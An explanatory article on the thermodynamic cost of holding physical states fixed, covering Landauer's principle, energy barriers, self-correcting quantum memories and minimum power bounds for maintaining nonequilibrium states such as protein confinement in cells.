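# The thermodynamic cost of holding a physical state fixed against noise and decay

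## What holding a state fixed means, and what free energy has to do with it

Physical objects change over time as heat shakes their atoms, charge leaks away, radiation breaks chemical bonds and use wears surfaces down. Holding a state fixed means keeping a chosen feature of an object the same despite this, and the thermodynamic question is how much energy that takes. The feature might be the direction of magnetisation in a grain on a hard disk, or the fold of a protein. Some objects keep such a feature without any supply of energy, while others need a continuous supply and lose the feature soon after it stops. The physics behind this difference is already present in the smallest possible memory, which stores a single 0 or 1.

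### One bit in two wells

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the physicist Rolf Landauer described a one-bit memory as a particle in an energy landscape with two dips, or wells. The particle represents 0 when it is in the left well and 1 when it is in the right. An energy barrier separates the wells, and the particle needs extra energy to cross it.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a real version, built in Lyon. Their particle was a silica bead two micrometres across, floating in water. A laser beam jumped between two points about a micrometre apart, ten thousand times a second, so fast that the bead felt two steady traps. Water molecules hit the bead all the time. The typical energy of these thermal kicks is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, which comes to about 4.1 × 10^-21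 joules at room temperature. Most kicks only jiggle the bead inside its well, but now and then a lucky run of them carries it over the top. With a barrier of a little more than 8 kT, the bead took about 3000 seconds, on average, to jump. When the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, the wait fell to about 10 seconds. (A particle can also tunnel through a barrier without climbing it, a quantum effect that *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) lists beside thermal jumping as a limit on a bit's lifetime.)

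*Cost of remembering a bit of information* (Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues, 2017) uses probability to describe what happens to a bit that nobody touches. If many copies of the memory all hold a 1, every particle starts near the bottom of the right-hand well. The particles soon spread out a little across the floor of that well. Then, much more slowly, some leak into the left-hand well, until half are on each side and the proportions stop changing. This final condition is equilibrium, the one a system settles into when left in contact with surroundings at one temperature, and the drift towards it is called relaxation. Each memory still gives a definite reading, because its particle is in one well or the other, but the reading is no longer related to what was originally written there.

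In the Lyon experiment, the bead settled inside its well in about 0.08 seconds but stayed there for 3000 seconds before jumping to the other. So for nearly all the time it stores the bit, the bead is in equilibrium with the water except for which well it occupies. A passive memory, which keeps its state through energy barriers and without a power supply, works on timescales between these two.

### Free energy, and what the second law demands

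Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. If W arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. For the bit, we can count wells instead of microscopic arrangements. A bit with a known value can be in only one well, so its entropy is k ln 1, or zero. A fully relaxed bit could be in either of two wells, so its entropy is k ln 2.

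Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a given temperature. It is F = E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. The two wells are equally deep, so a known bit and a relaxed one have the same energy, but the known bit has k ln 2 less entropy and therefore kT ln 2 more free energy. In principle, a machine could extract up to kT ln 2 of work from this surplus by letting the particle push against a load as it spreads from one well into both, as a gas pushes a piston. If the particle spreads without pushing a load, the lost free energy can't be recovered. This loss is called dissipation, and dividing it by the temperature gives the entropy produced. The loss is gradual. A bit with a 1 per cent chance of having flipped still has 92 per cent of its surplus, and one with a 10 per cent chance has 53 per cent.

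The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of a system and its surroundings together does not fall, on average. For the present subject the useful case is a system that is steady, so that its own energy and entropy no longer change, in surroundings at temperature T. Suppose that processes inside it nevertheless produce entropy at some rate σ. That entropy cannot pile up, because the system is steady, so it has to leave, carried by heat at a rate Tσ. The energy cannot run down either, so work or fuel has to come in at the same rate:

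power needed = Tσ

Under the second law, σ can be zero but not negative. When it is zero, the state needs no power, however orderly or improbable it looks.

An observer who sees only that something stays the same cannot tell which case applies. Landauer made the point with the hardware of 1961. Magnetic cores and thin magnetic films hold a bit without dissipating anything. An electronic flip-flop is just as steady to look at, but it stays that way only while current runs through it. Landauer also noticed that ink on paper and holes in punched cards belong with the unpowered devices for a slightly different reason: no well pulls the ink back to its place, and the writing survives because the ink diffuses so slowly. (For magnetic materials, at least, he suspected that slowness of this sort comes down to barriers again on a fine enough scale.)

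Living cells provide an example of a steady state that needs a continuous supply of free energy. *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (Horowitz, Zhou and England, 2017) considers two working protein molecules that tend to stick together in a useless clump. Helper proteins called chaperones, which run on the cell's fuel molecule ATP, pull the clumps apart. The share of working molecules can stay constant for as long as the fuel lasts, but proteins keep clumping by one route and being separated by another, and each cycle dissipates free energy. The minimum free energy the cell must use depends on how far the target state is from equilibrium and how quickly the proteins would relax towards equilibrium.

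### Landauer's principle puts a price on erasing

Resetting a bit whose value is unknown dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. This figure comes from Landauer's paper, and people often mistake it for the energy needed to store information.

He starts with the task of leaving the particle in the 1 well. If we know the particle is already there, there is nothing to do. If we know it is in the 0 well, we can push it over the barrier and recover on the way down all the energy used on the way up. Neither case takes any net energy, but the procedures differ, and choosing between them requires knowing the bit. A computer's reset has to use one procedure for both cases, without knowing the bit. No such procedure exists in a frictionless system, because the laws of mechanics are reversible, and running the procedure backwards would have to take a single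 starting condition to two different outcomes. The reset therefore needs some friction, which produces heat. Resetting a bit that might be in either well lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Bérut and colleagues carried out this reset on their bead by lowering the barrier, dragging the bead towards the 0 side by moving the water cell past the laser, and raising the barrier again. They ran each version of the procedure a few hundred times and averaged the heat. Slower resets gave off less heat. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow reset gave an average of 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.693 kT, with an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT on each measured point. Some single runs fell below the minimum because a series of kicks happened to push the bead the right way, but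 the limit applies only to the average. They measured only the heat from the dragging, and used calculation and simulation to argue that lowering and raising the barrier added little.

Keeping a bit, unlike resetting it, leaves a 0 as 0 and a 1 as 1. No two histories merge, so the entropy of the data does not fall, and Landauer's argument gives a minimum dissipation of zero. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, says that copying data onto a blank register and measurement can also be done in principle without dissipating energy. Even deletion need not dissipate energy if a second copy, known to be identical, guides it. The philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton object that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the second law. Bennett largely agrees, but defends the principle as a way to correct the mistaken belief, held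 by von Neumann and Brillouin among others, that every elementary act of handling information must dissipate about kT. The idea that storing a bit must dissipate kT ln 2 is a similar mistake.

Holding a bit fixed can also involve erasure, because noise makes its state uncertain and correcting it means removing that uncertainty. If the bit has flipped with probability p, this takes at least kT[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] of free energy. The minimum is 0.056 kT at p = 1 per cent and rises to kT ln 2 at p = 1/2. Reaching this minimum requires a procedure designed for the particular value of p. Correction also requires a record of the bit's intended state, such as a spare copy, because a flip cannot be detected from the bit alone.

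### Three separate bills

Much confusion about the free energy that order requires comes from not distinguishing between what it takes to make a state, to hold it, and to restore it after damage.

Making a state takes a one-time input of energy, measured in joules. One example is resetting a bit before its first use. Horowitz and colleagues describe another approach, which is to reshape the energy landscape so that the wanted state becomes the equilibrium. In the two-well memory, this would mean making one well much deeper than the other. The change uses free energy once, and afterwards the system stays in the wanted state without further input because it relaxes towards that state. The two-well system would no longer work as a memory, since it could hold only one value, but the method works very well for keeping one thing in one condition. It is not always possible, however. Cells mostly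 cannot change the energies of their proteins, so they use free energy to run chaperones.

The power needed to hold a state fixed is a rate, measured in joules per second, and it can be zero. A figure such as kT ln 2 is an amount of energy, so it gives a holding power only when we also specify how often the memory must use that much energy.

Restoring a state takes some number of joules per repair. If damage is rare, this energy hardly matters. If damage keeps coming, the repairs draw steady power, which looks the same on an energy meter as power used for holding. Active repair, which continually detects and reverses errors, is this kind of restoring. Refresh, the periodic reading and rewriting that some computer memories need, falls somewhere between holding and restoring. It pushes a drifting state back towards the middle of its well before the state can cross out of it. As Chiuchiù and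 colleagues point out, refresh doesn't correct errors, so a bit that has already crossed is rewritten with the wrong value.

### Negative entropy and the unfed crystal

Erwin Schrödinger's *What is Life?* (1944) did much to popularize the belief that maintaining any kind of order requires a continual supply of free energy. Schrödinger asked how an organism avoids decaying to equilibrium, and answered: "What an organism feeds upon is negative entropy." It takes in well-ordered matter as food and gets rid of the entropy it inevitably produces. Nicholson (2025), in *What Is Life? Revisited*, traces this idea through earlier writers, including Schrödinger's friend the chemist Frederick Donnan, who in 1928 identified the free energy of the environment as the sole source of life's activity.

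Physicists disliked the phrase "negative entropy", so Schrödinger added a note to the chapter. He wrote that he would have used "free energy" for an audience of physicists, but had avoided it because it sounds too much like plain energy to ordinary readers. He also corrected his argument after the physicist Francis Simon pointed out that it could not explain why people eat organic compounds and not charcoal or powdered diamond. Schrödinger took back his mockery of menus that list calories and said that the energy in food does matter, partly because the body has to replace the heat it gives off to dispose of surplus entropy.

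The corrected statement holds for organisms, but not for everything orderly. Schrödinger's premise was that every process in nature produces entropy, and an organism is full of processes. A grain of salt in a dry jar is at least as orderly, but no process in it is producing entropy. Below the salt's melting point, the atoms release enough energy by forming a lattice to outweigh the entropy they lose, so the lattice has the lower free energy and is the equilibrium state. It needs no supply of free energy to stay ordered. Simon's diamond doesn't need one either, though it is well out of equilibrium with the oxygen in the air and would release a good deal of heat if it burned. At room temperature, a barrier stops that reaction from starting.

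In his book, Schrödinger argued that a gene lasts because strong chemical bonds hold its atoms in place, as in a crystal. Nicholson agrees about the bonds but attributes the high accuracy of heredity mainly to proteins that proofread and repair DNA, a process that uses a considerable part of the cell's energy. DNA therefore relies on energy barriers to resist one kind of disturbance and on repair, which uses free energy, to correct another.

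The choice between them, for a gene or anything else, depends first on whether a barrier can suppress the disturbance. A barrier can usually suppress thermal kicks. Landauer and his colleague John Swanson noted that even a single particle can store a bit at room temperature if moving it takes several electronvolts, which is more than a hundred times kT. A higher barrier is little help against a fast particle of radiation, which carries far more energy than any chemical bond can withstand. If no barrier or other control can reduce the rate of disturbance, the noise is persistent, and the power needed for repair depends on how often faults occur. If each fault needs the same repair, correcting one every millisecond takes about thirty trillion times as much power as correcting one every thousand years.

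## Theory: states that energy barriers hold without a power supply

How long an energy barrier protects a state from thermal kicks follows from a short formula. The chemist Svante Arrhenius found its exponential form in 1889 in the rates of chemical reactions, and in 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived it for a particle escaping from a well:

lifetime = attempt time × exp(barrier/kT)

The attempt time is roughly how long each try at the barrier takes the particle. The kicks give it enough energy to cross with a chance of about exp(−barrier/kT) per try, so it needs exp(barrier/kT) tries on average. The laser-trapped bead in Lyon behaved this way. A barrier of 8 kT takes about 3000 tries and one of 2.2 kT takes about nine, so the waits of 3000 and 10 seconds that the experimenters saw both correspond to an attempt time of about a second.

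Atoms and tiny magnetic grains move much faster than a bead in water, and physicists often take their attempt time to be about a nanosecond (10^-9 seconds). A barrier of 40 kT then gives a lifetime of about 7.5 years, and a barrier of 60 kT gives about 3.6 billion years. Raising the barrier by half thus multiplies the lifetime by nearly 500 million. At room temperature, 60 kT is only about 1.5 electronvolts, less than half the energy of a single bond between two carbon atoms.

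Neither barrier needs a continuing supply of energy. The particle takes energy from its surroundings in one kick and gives it back in another, so no net heat flows, and the barrier's height stays constant over time.

These lifetimes are averages, because jumps happen at random. One per cent of bits with a 60 kT barrier will have jumped after 36 million years. A large store needs higher barriers than a single bit to last as long without a jump, because any of its bits may jump first. With a trillion such bits, the first jump comes after just over a day, and extending that to 3.6 billion years takes another 28 kT of barrier per bit. *Thermodynamic stability criteria for a quantum memory* (Chesi, Loss and colleagues, 2009) derives a similar trade-off. If the smallest disturbance of a quantum memory with n parts takes an energy Δ, the memory's guaranteed lifetime scales as exp(Δ/kT)/n.

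A state's lifetime depends as much on temperature as on the barrier. A barrier of 60 kT at 300 kelvin is only 45 kT at 400 kelvin, so the lifetime falls from 3.6 billion years to about 1100. This is one reason durable storage media, dormant spores and frozen animals keep better in the cold.

### Making the wanted state the equilibrium

A barrier only delays relaxation, whereas reshaping the energy landscape makes the system relax to the desired state. Horowitz and colleagues show that for state i to have probability p_i, its energy should be exactly −kT ln p_i.

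For the particle to be in the left well all but a millionth of the time, the right well must be 13.8 kT higher. Raising the right well slowly, while the particle can still cross between the wells, takes slightly less than kT ln 2 of work, which is the free energy difference between the two distributions. The state then lasts indefinitely, because a particle that strays to the right soon falls back. A high barrier would be a drawback because it would slow the return.

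A memory needs wells of nearly equal depth, so only the barrier holds the stored value in place, and any accidental tilt favours one value over the other.

### Strong memories from weak parts

Many weak interactions can together create a high energy barrier. The standard example is the two-dimensional Ising model, a square grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that each point up or down. Two neighbours that point in opposite directions form a broken bond, which has an energy 2J higher than a bond between two that agree. The grid stores one bit as the direction in which most spins point.

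At a temperature where kT equals J, flipping one spin inside an aligned region breaks four bonds and takes 8 kT of energy, about the height of the barrier in the Lyon experiment. With an attempt time of a nanosecond, each spin flips every three microseconds or so. It soon flips back, because that lowers the energy. The stored bit reverses only if a droplet of flipped spins grows until it takes over the grid, and the droplet's energy rises with the length of its boundary. According to the Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of codes, the energy needed to flip a region scales with its surface, which grows with the region in any dimension above one.

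Energy is only half of the calculation, because a long boundary can take many shapes. Rudolf Peierls dealt with this in 1936, in an argument that Liu, Ma and Fang (2026) reuse in *Robust Quantum Memory in Thermal Equilibrium*. A boundary of length ℓ has a thermal weight of exp(−2Jℓ/kT). At each step it can go straight on, turn left or turn right, so at most 3^ℓ boundaries of that length start from a given point. Their combined probability is at most

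(3 exp(−2J/kT))^ℓ

When the bracket is below one, long boundaries are exponentially rare. For the stored bit to flip in a grid 100 spins across, a boundary must at some point stretch from one edge to the opposite one. At kT = J, the energy contributes a factor of about 10^-87 and the number of possible shapes a factor of about 10^48, which bounds the probability of such a boundary at about 10^-39. Each additional row of spins cuts this bound by more than half. The bit's lifetime therefore grows exponentially with the width of the grid, even though the individual spins flip hundreds of thousands of times a second.

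A one-dimensional chain fails because flipping a block of spins breaks only two bonds, one at each end, however long the block is. Once a block has formed, its ends can move along the chain without any additional energy. A longer chain only adds places for blocks to form. If each bond takes 10 kT to break, five times as much as in the grid above, a chain of a million spins has about 45 broken bonds at any moment, and the majority direction is a poor guide to the stored state.

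### Quantum memories and the problem of dimension

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Heat can swap the 0 and the 1 (a bit flip) or reverse the sign between the two parts of the combination (a phase flip), and a memory needs a barrier against both. Reading the individual qubits destroys the information, so the memory cannot rely on a simple majority vote. Terhal (2015), in *Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Memories*, describes the usual remedy, which is to spread the information over many qubits and measure only parity checks. These checks show whether a small group of qubits is consistent without revealing the value of any one of them. In active error correction, a machine measures the checks repeatedly and repairs the errors it finds. A passive quantum memory instead uses a material in which every violated check adds to the material's energy. Physicists call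 such a memory self-correcting if, below some fixed temperature, its lifetime grows without limit as the memory gets larger. Many now require the lifetime to grow exponentially in some power of the memory's size.

The best-known candidate is Alexei Kitaev's toric code. In two dimensions, its errors line up in strings, and only the two ends of a string violate checks. Each end adds 2J of energy, however far apart the ends are. A string that winds all the way round the system changes the stored qubit, so the memory has the same weakness as the one-dimensional chain. According to Chesi and colleagues, Robert Alicki and co-workers proved that making the two-dimensional code larger does not lengthen its life. Sergey Bravyi and Barbara Terhal showed in 2009 that every two-dimensional stabilizer code, the general type that includes the toric code, has the same kind of string. A two-dimensional memory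 with very strong interactions could still last a long time under the Arrhenius–Kramers law, but adding qubits could not make up for weak interactions.

In four spatial dimensions, the toric code can protect a stored quantum state from thermal noise without a power supply. Errors form membranes, and the violated checks lie along each membrane's edge, a closed loop whose energy is proportional to its length. Peierls's argument still applies, and the lifetime grows exponentially with n^(1/4) for n qubits. Nobody can build a memory in four dimensions, and for more than twenty years it remained open whether three dimensions would be enough.

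In the three-dimensional toric code, one kind of error spreads as membranes, but the other spreads as strings. In 2011 Jeongwan Haah found the cubic code, which has no strings and in which errors spread in fractal patterns. Its energy barrier grows only with the logarithm of its size, and above a size that depends on temperature, enlarging the system no longer makes it last longer. *Universally Certifying Partially Self-Correcting Quantum Memories in 3D Translation-Invariant Stabilizer Codes* (2026) calls such memories partially self-correcting. Haah also proved that no three-dimensional stabilizer code with a regularly repeating pattern can have a barrier that grows faster than the logarithm of its size.

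Kamil Michnicki gave up the repeating pattern and welded blocks of toric code together. The resulting energy barrier grows as a power of the number of qubits, but later analysis indicated that the lifetime does not grow with size. At any fixed temperature, the number of routes over the barrier grows fast enough to cancel the effect of its height. For the lifetime to grow, the free-energy barrier must grow, which is the energy barrier minus the temperature times the entropy of those routes.

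### The three-dimensional construction of 2026

In May 2026, Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lin (2026) settled the question in *A passive self-correcting quantum memory in three dimensions*. They proved that there is a series of ever larger memories, each holding one qubit, with a critical temperature T_c above zero and an exponent η above zero that are the same for every size. At any temperature below T_c,

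lifetime ≥ exp(constant × n^η)

where n is the number of physical qubits. Each term in the energy involves only qubits within a fixed distance of one another, and the number of qubits in any unit of volume stays below a fixed limit, so the memory really does fit into three-dimensional space.

The theorem assumes that the memory exchanges heat weakly with surroundings at one temperature, through local events, and that earlier exchanges do not affect later ones. It also assumes that everything about the system except the stored qubit starts in equilibrium. Recovering the qubit requires measuring the checks and running a decoding procedure. Storage takes no power, but this claim does not extend to preparation or readout. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether simple cooling can bring the memory to its starting state in a reasonable time, since the system may get stuck behind energy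 barriers.

The construction begins with a small patch of two-dimensional code and enlarges it in rounds. In each round, every small square becomes two parallel sheets joined by a strip. Errors of one kind now have to disturb both sheets, so they violate twice as many checks. The next round does the same for errors of the other kind. Repeating this would pack too much material into the same space, so each round also stretches the structure and shifts its corners by random amounts. The Lovász local lemma, a theorem from probability, guarantees that some choice of shifts keeps the density within bounds.

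After 2k rounds, any path from one stored state to another must pass through a connected cluster of about 2^k violated checks. The number of qubits, n, also grows exponentially with k, so 2^k is a power of n. There are at most about B^m clusters of m violated checks, for some constant B, so at a low enough temperature the energy outweighs the number of clusters, as in Peierls's argument. Here the doubling protects the memory at every scale, whereas Michnicki's code has the poor thermal behaviour of the large blocks it was made from.

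The construction is so far useless as a practical design. *Robust Passive Quantum Memory in Three Dimensions, Part I* (Hayden, 2026) works out the constants for a slight variant with three sheets instead of two. Each round stretches the structure by a factor of 5.4 × 10^24, and η is about 0.0012. The memory would have to be about 10^281 sites across for the number of lattice sites raised to the power η to reach 10, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The proof also covers only temperatures below roughly 10^-51 of the interaction energy.

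Much of this comes from the methods of proof. Balasubramanian and colleagues put the critical temperature of their version far higher, with a bound that falls only as the logarithm of the stretching factor. They also outline a version without random shifts, for which Hayden gives a stretching factor of 8, but they have not fully proved its lifetime.

Guo's *Self-Correcting 3D Surface Code with Growing Local Dimension* (2026) describes a simpler structure, which has a repeating pattern in its interior and uses parts with many levels in place of qubits. To change the stored state, a string of errors has to shift successive parts by 1, 2, 4, 8 levels and so on, and heat moves a part by only one level at a time. Guo proved that with N parts and a number of levels proportional to N, the lifetime grows at least as the exponential of a constant times N^(1/3). But the proof depends on noise causing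 only one-level shifts, and every part has to become more complicated as the memory grows.

### Imperfect energies

In the basic versions of these models, the energies are exactly as designed. Real materials have impurities and stray fields, which can give one stored value a lower energy than the others.

The Ising magnet is sensitive to a weak magnetic field h. A droplet of spins that point along the field lowers the energy in proportion to its area and raises it in proportion to its boundary. For a square droplet of side s, the net energy change is 8Js − 2hs², which peaks at 8J²/h when s = 2J/h. Past that size the droplet grows by itself, so once the magnet is wider than this, the barrier depends on the field and no longer on the magnet's size. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (2026) gives the lifetime of the disfavoured state as about exp(C/h), where C depends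 on the temperature. This can still be very long. If h is a hundredth of J, the droplet has to reach 200 spins across and the barrier is 800J, before any allowance for entropy.

The field can do this because every spin is correlated with the stored bit. Liu and colleagues identify two properties that protect a memory from both heat and small errors in its energies. First, each disturbance must be removable by local changes, which makes the energy of large disturbances grow with their size. Second, any small group of parts must look the same whatever value is stored, so that a weak local disturbance cannot favour one value. The Ising magnet has only the first property and the two-dimensional toric code only the second.

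For classical bits, Thorngren (2026) proved in *Perturbatively Stable Self-Correcting Classical Memory from Gauge Averaging* that a three-dimensional model by Franz Wegner, in which no single spin reveals the stored bit, keeps the bit under any small enough change to its energies. Up to a critical temperature, the model tolerates larger changes when it is warmer. In *A thermally and perturbatively stable classical spin model in two dimensions*, Balasubramanian, Davydova and colleagues (2026) found a similar model in two dimensions, which many physicists had believed impossible. They built it by alternating steps that raise the energy needed to create errors with steps that hide the stored bit from local disturbances.

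Cooling cannot remove every excitation from a quantum memory, because a perturbation creates and destroys small ones even at absolute zero. Liu and colleagues calculate that in a four-dimensional toric code with a perturbation of 0.01J, these quantum fluctuations outnumber thermal excitations once kT falls below about 0.6J. However, the fluctuations are short-lived. They reduce the energy needed to form a large loop but do not eliminate it, and the memory's lifetime still grows exponentially with the width of the system. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a three-dimensional memory could also achieve this exponential growth.

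Hayden's paper, which came out the following month, shows that the three-sheet code withstands heat when its energies are exact, and that it withstands weak perturbations at absolute zero. A companion paper covers heat and short-range perturbations together, down to a minimum temperature proportional to the strength of the perturbation. Google's AI model Gemini 4 Argon did most of the detailed reasoning, and the proof checker Lean verified the central theorems of both papers. The question is still not fully answered, because Liu and colleagues asked for a lifetime that grows exponentially with the width of the system, and the lifetime in Hayden's result grows far more slowly.

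### Finite size, cold surroundings and thermal noise

Each of these theorems concerns a series of memories of increasing size. Any single memory is finite, so its barrier and lifetime are finite too. A designer can choose a size large enough for any required finite lifetime.

The surroundings also have to stay below the critical temperature. This takes no power if the environment is already cold enough. Otherwise a refrigerator has to run for as long as heat leaks in, so a memory that uses no power itself may still depend on a power supply. Pumping one joule of heat from a memory at 0.1 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin takes at least about 3000 joules of work.

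A more basic objection concerns the kind of noise. In *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes*, Drechsler, Oreg and Aharonov (October 2026) point out that heat both causes and removes errors in a passive memory. It removes them because thermal exchanges favour steps that lower the energy. Noise from other sources need not favour such steps. Depolarising noise, for example, scrambles a qubit regardless of energy.

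They doubt that engineered devices will meet only thermal noise. All known self-correcting quantum memories rely on interactions among four or more particles at once, and they do not expect hardware to have such interactions naturally. Engineers would have to imitate them with a device whose real energies are different. The imitated energies form the barrier, but there is then little reason to expect the main noise to be thermal with respect to them.

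Under noise such as depolarisation, a quantum system that relies on its energies alone can keep information only for a time that grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from a million qubits to a trillion would just double that time. A small admixture of non-thermal noise is less harmful, but in Liu and colleagues' analysis, departures from thermal behaviour add to the error as they accumulate, so the guarantee eventually fails.

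The objection is weaker for ordinary magnets and crystals, whose barriers come from the material's own interactions, although radiation can still overcome them. It is strong for engineered quantum memories. Drechsler and colleagues conclude that such devices need a way to remove the entropy that noise adds, through resets or through built-in local correction such as Toom's rule, a majority vote among neighbouring cells.

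## Theory: the least power that holds a system away from equilibrium

Some states are neither at equilibrium nor surrounded by a high barrier, such as the working state of proteins that chaperones keep from clumping. Holding a system in such a state takes power, and Horowitz and colleagues calculated the minimum required.

### The model

The system has several states with fixed energies, and heat makes it jump between them at random. Each pair of connected states has a natural rate, in jumps per second, for each direction. In equilibrium, jumps from one state to another are exactly as frequent as jumps back, a condition called detailed balance.

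The target is a set of state probabilities that differs from the equilibrium one. A controller holds the system there by adding new transitions between states, driven by fuel or another outside source, while the natural transitions continue at their original rates. In the protein example, the added transition is a chaperone pulling a clump apart as a molecule of ATP breaks down.

Every driven link must also work in reverse, though perhaps very rarely. Each forward jump adds entropy to the surroundings equal to k times the logarithm of the ratio of the forward rate to the backward rate. ATP releases about 20 kT per molecule (Brandes 2026, *The Preservation Tradeoff*). An ATP-driven link between two states of equal energy therefore has a forward rate nearly 500 million times its backward rate.

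### Deriving the bound

Take one link, and suppose that while the system is in the target state, a jumps per second cross it in one direction and b in the other. The link produces entropy at the rate

k(a − b) ln(a/b)

Both factors are positive if a is larger than b and negative if a is smaller. Their product is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the traffic balances.

The total entropy production is the sum over the natural links and the driven ones. A designer can choose the driven links, but the best they can do is add nothing. The contribution of the natural links depends only on the natural rates and the target probabilities, so no choice of controller can reduce it. If everything exchanges heat with surroundings at one temperature, then

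power ≥ kT × the sum of (a − b) ln(a/b) over the natural links

If the controller stops, the probabilities are still at their target values in the first instant, so the natural jumps dissipate free energy at the same rate as before, but nothing replaces it. The minimum power is therefore the rate at which the system would begin to lose free energy if control stopped, and we can calculate it without knowing anything about the controller.

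Horowitz and colleagues checked the result on randomly generated six-state networks. They searched numerically for the driven rates that dissipated least while keeping all six states equally likely. As they allowed higher driven rates, the dissipation fell to the bound.

### A bit that escapes once a second

The simplest case has two wells of equal depth, with a barrier low enough for the particle to escape from either well once a second on average. Suppose we want it in the left well 99.9 per cent of the time. Then the particle naturally jumps out of the left well an average of 0.999 times per second and back in 0.001 times, a net loss of 0.998 jumps per second. Multiplying this by ln(0.999/0.001), which is about 6.9, gives a minimum power of about 6.9 kT per second, or 2.8 × 10^-20 watts. One ATP molecule every three seconds would supply it. Holding the particle in the left well 99.9999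 per cent of the time takes at least 13.8 kT per second.

For an escape rate r and a probability p of being in the wanted well, the formula is

power ≥ kT × r(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p))

When the probability of error, ε, is small, the minimum power is close to kT × r ln(1/ε). It is proportional to the escape rate, r, but grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Each tenfold cut in ε therefore adds 2.3 kT per escape, and eliminating errors entirely would take infinite power.

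The logarithm comes from the difference in crowding between the two sides. If a thousand copies of the bit have 999 particles on the left and one on the right, moving that one back to the left is like pushing gas from a thin region into a dense one, and it takes kT ln 999 of work, or 6.9 kT.

The minimum power for periodic correction is slightly higher than for continuous control. If the bit drifts for two milliseconds after each correction, its probability of error rises from zero to 0.2 per cent and averages 0.1 per cent. Removing that uncertainty takes at least 0.0144 kT each time, so about 500 corrections a second take at least 7.2 kT per second.

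A passive memory can use zero power because it only has to decay slowly, whereas the bound applies to holding a state indefinitely. Left alone, the bit above stays at least 99.9 per cent reliable for only a millisecond. A bit with a 40 kT barrier, which escapes once in 7.5 years, stays that reliable for nearly three days, and the minimum energy needed to keep it there indefinitely is 6.9 kT every 7.5 years. Where a designer can raise the barrier, another 7 kT cuts the minimum power about a thousandfold, while accepting a thousand times as many errors, 0.1 per cent instead of 0.0001 per cent, only halves it.

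If the wanted state has a higher energy than the other, the energy difference in units of kT adds to the logarithm. With a difference of 5 kT and one escape per second from the wanted state, 99.9 per cent reliability takes at least 11.9 kT per second. If the wanted state is 6.9 kT lower, the two terms cancel and the power is zero, because the system is then in the wanted state 99.9 per cent of the time at equilibrium.

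### Why fast control is cheapest

A driven link adds no dissipation when its traffic is equal in both directions, but it has to carry a net flow to make up for the particles that escape naturally. It can carry this flow with almost no added dissipation if the traffic is heavy in both directions and the net flow is a small fraction of it.

In the two-well example, the controller has to return a net of about one particle per second to the left well. For that same net rate, the total power gets closer to the minimum the more often the controller also moves the particle the wrong way, to the right. With eleven moves left and ten right each second, the total power is 7.0 kT per second, barely above the minimum. With two moves left and one right, it is 7.6 kT per second. If the controller makes only one wrong move every hundred seconds, the total rises to 11.5 kT per second, and a repair that never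 ran backwards would take infinite power.

Real controllers use more than the minimum power, partly because fuel comes in packets of fixed size. If each repair uses one ATP molecule, the two-well system uses about 20 kT per second, three times the minimum. The bound shows that most of this energy goes into ensuring that the repairs almost never run backwards.

Speed itself can also increase the work required. "Fast" in the model means that the driven link has high rates in both directions, as a reaction with a good catalyst does. Dragging a particle through a fluid, by contrast, takes more work at higher speed because friction is fixed. In *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a particle in one dimension whose controller can apply only simple forces. They found that the least work for a very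 fast erasure is inversely proportional to the time allowed. A controller that corrects a bit in separate bursts can therefore use more energy if it shortens each burst.

A machine that repeats one fixed cycle can also waste energy because its design minimizes waste for only one distribution of starting states, and the actual distribution can change from cycle to cycle. *Strengthened second law for periodic processes* (2026) derives a minimum entropy production for all such machines. This minimum is above zero whenever the cycle is not logically invertible, meaning that the starting state cannot always be determined from the final state. Error correction is not logically invertible because it takes a right bit and a wrong bit to the same value.

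The controller also has to detect what needs correcting. *Energetic cost of feedback control* (Ehrich, Still and Sivak, 2022) emphasizes that the controller is itself a physical object, and that running it takes at least enough work to compensate for the entropy it removes. *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle* (2026) models a self-propelled particle that steers to stay near a target. At the model's most efficient settings, sensing and steering dissipate comparable amounts of energy.

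### Protein repair and protein location

Horowitz and colleagues drew two lessons for cells, the first about repair. The logarithmic rule also holds for a molecule with many damaged forms, with r as the total rate of damage. At high reliability, the energies of those forms hardly matter. Other physicists had earlier derived limits with the same scaling specifically for biochemical error correction.

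The second lesson is about keeping proteins in one part of a cell. Cells contain compartments without membranes, and some of these might be held together by driven processes rather than by attraction between molecules. Horowitz and colleagues considered a small protein that diffuses freely, with no membrane and no attraction to hold it, and asked what it would take to confine it to a cube of side L. The bound becomes

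power ≥ 3kT × D(2π/L)²

where D is the diffusion coefficient. For green fluorescent protein, D is about 26 square micrometres per second. With L at one micrometre, the minimum is about 3100 kT per second, or somewhat more than a hundred ATP molecules per second for each protein. A cube a tenth as wide would need a hundred times as much.

This is between one and a hundred times the rate at which growing microbes give off heat, per protein. The figure is this large because the proteins escape quickly. A free protein of this kind diffuses a micrometre in a few hundredths of a second at most. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the energy needed could strongly affect when a cell benefits from confining proteins this way. Their model gives the power needed to confine proteins without barriers, not the power cells actually use. If the proteins attract one another enough to separate into droplets,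 the compartment is at equilibrium and needs no power, though the attraction also slows the proteins down. A membrane reduces the escape rate, so a cell has to make up only for what leaks through, as it does with ions.

### Feedback, extra states and added molecules

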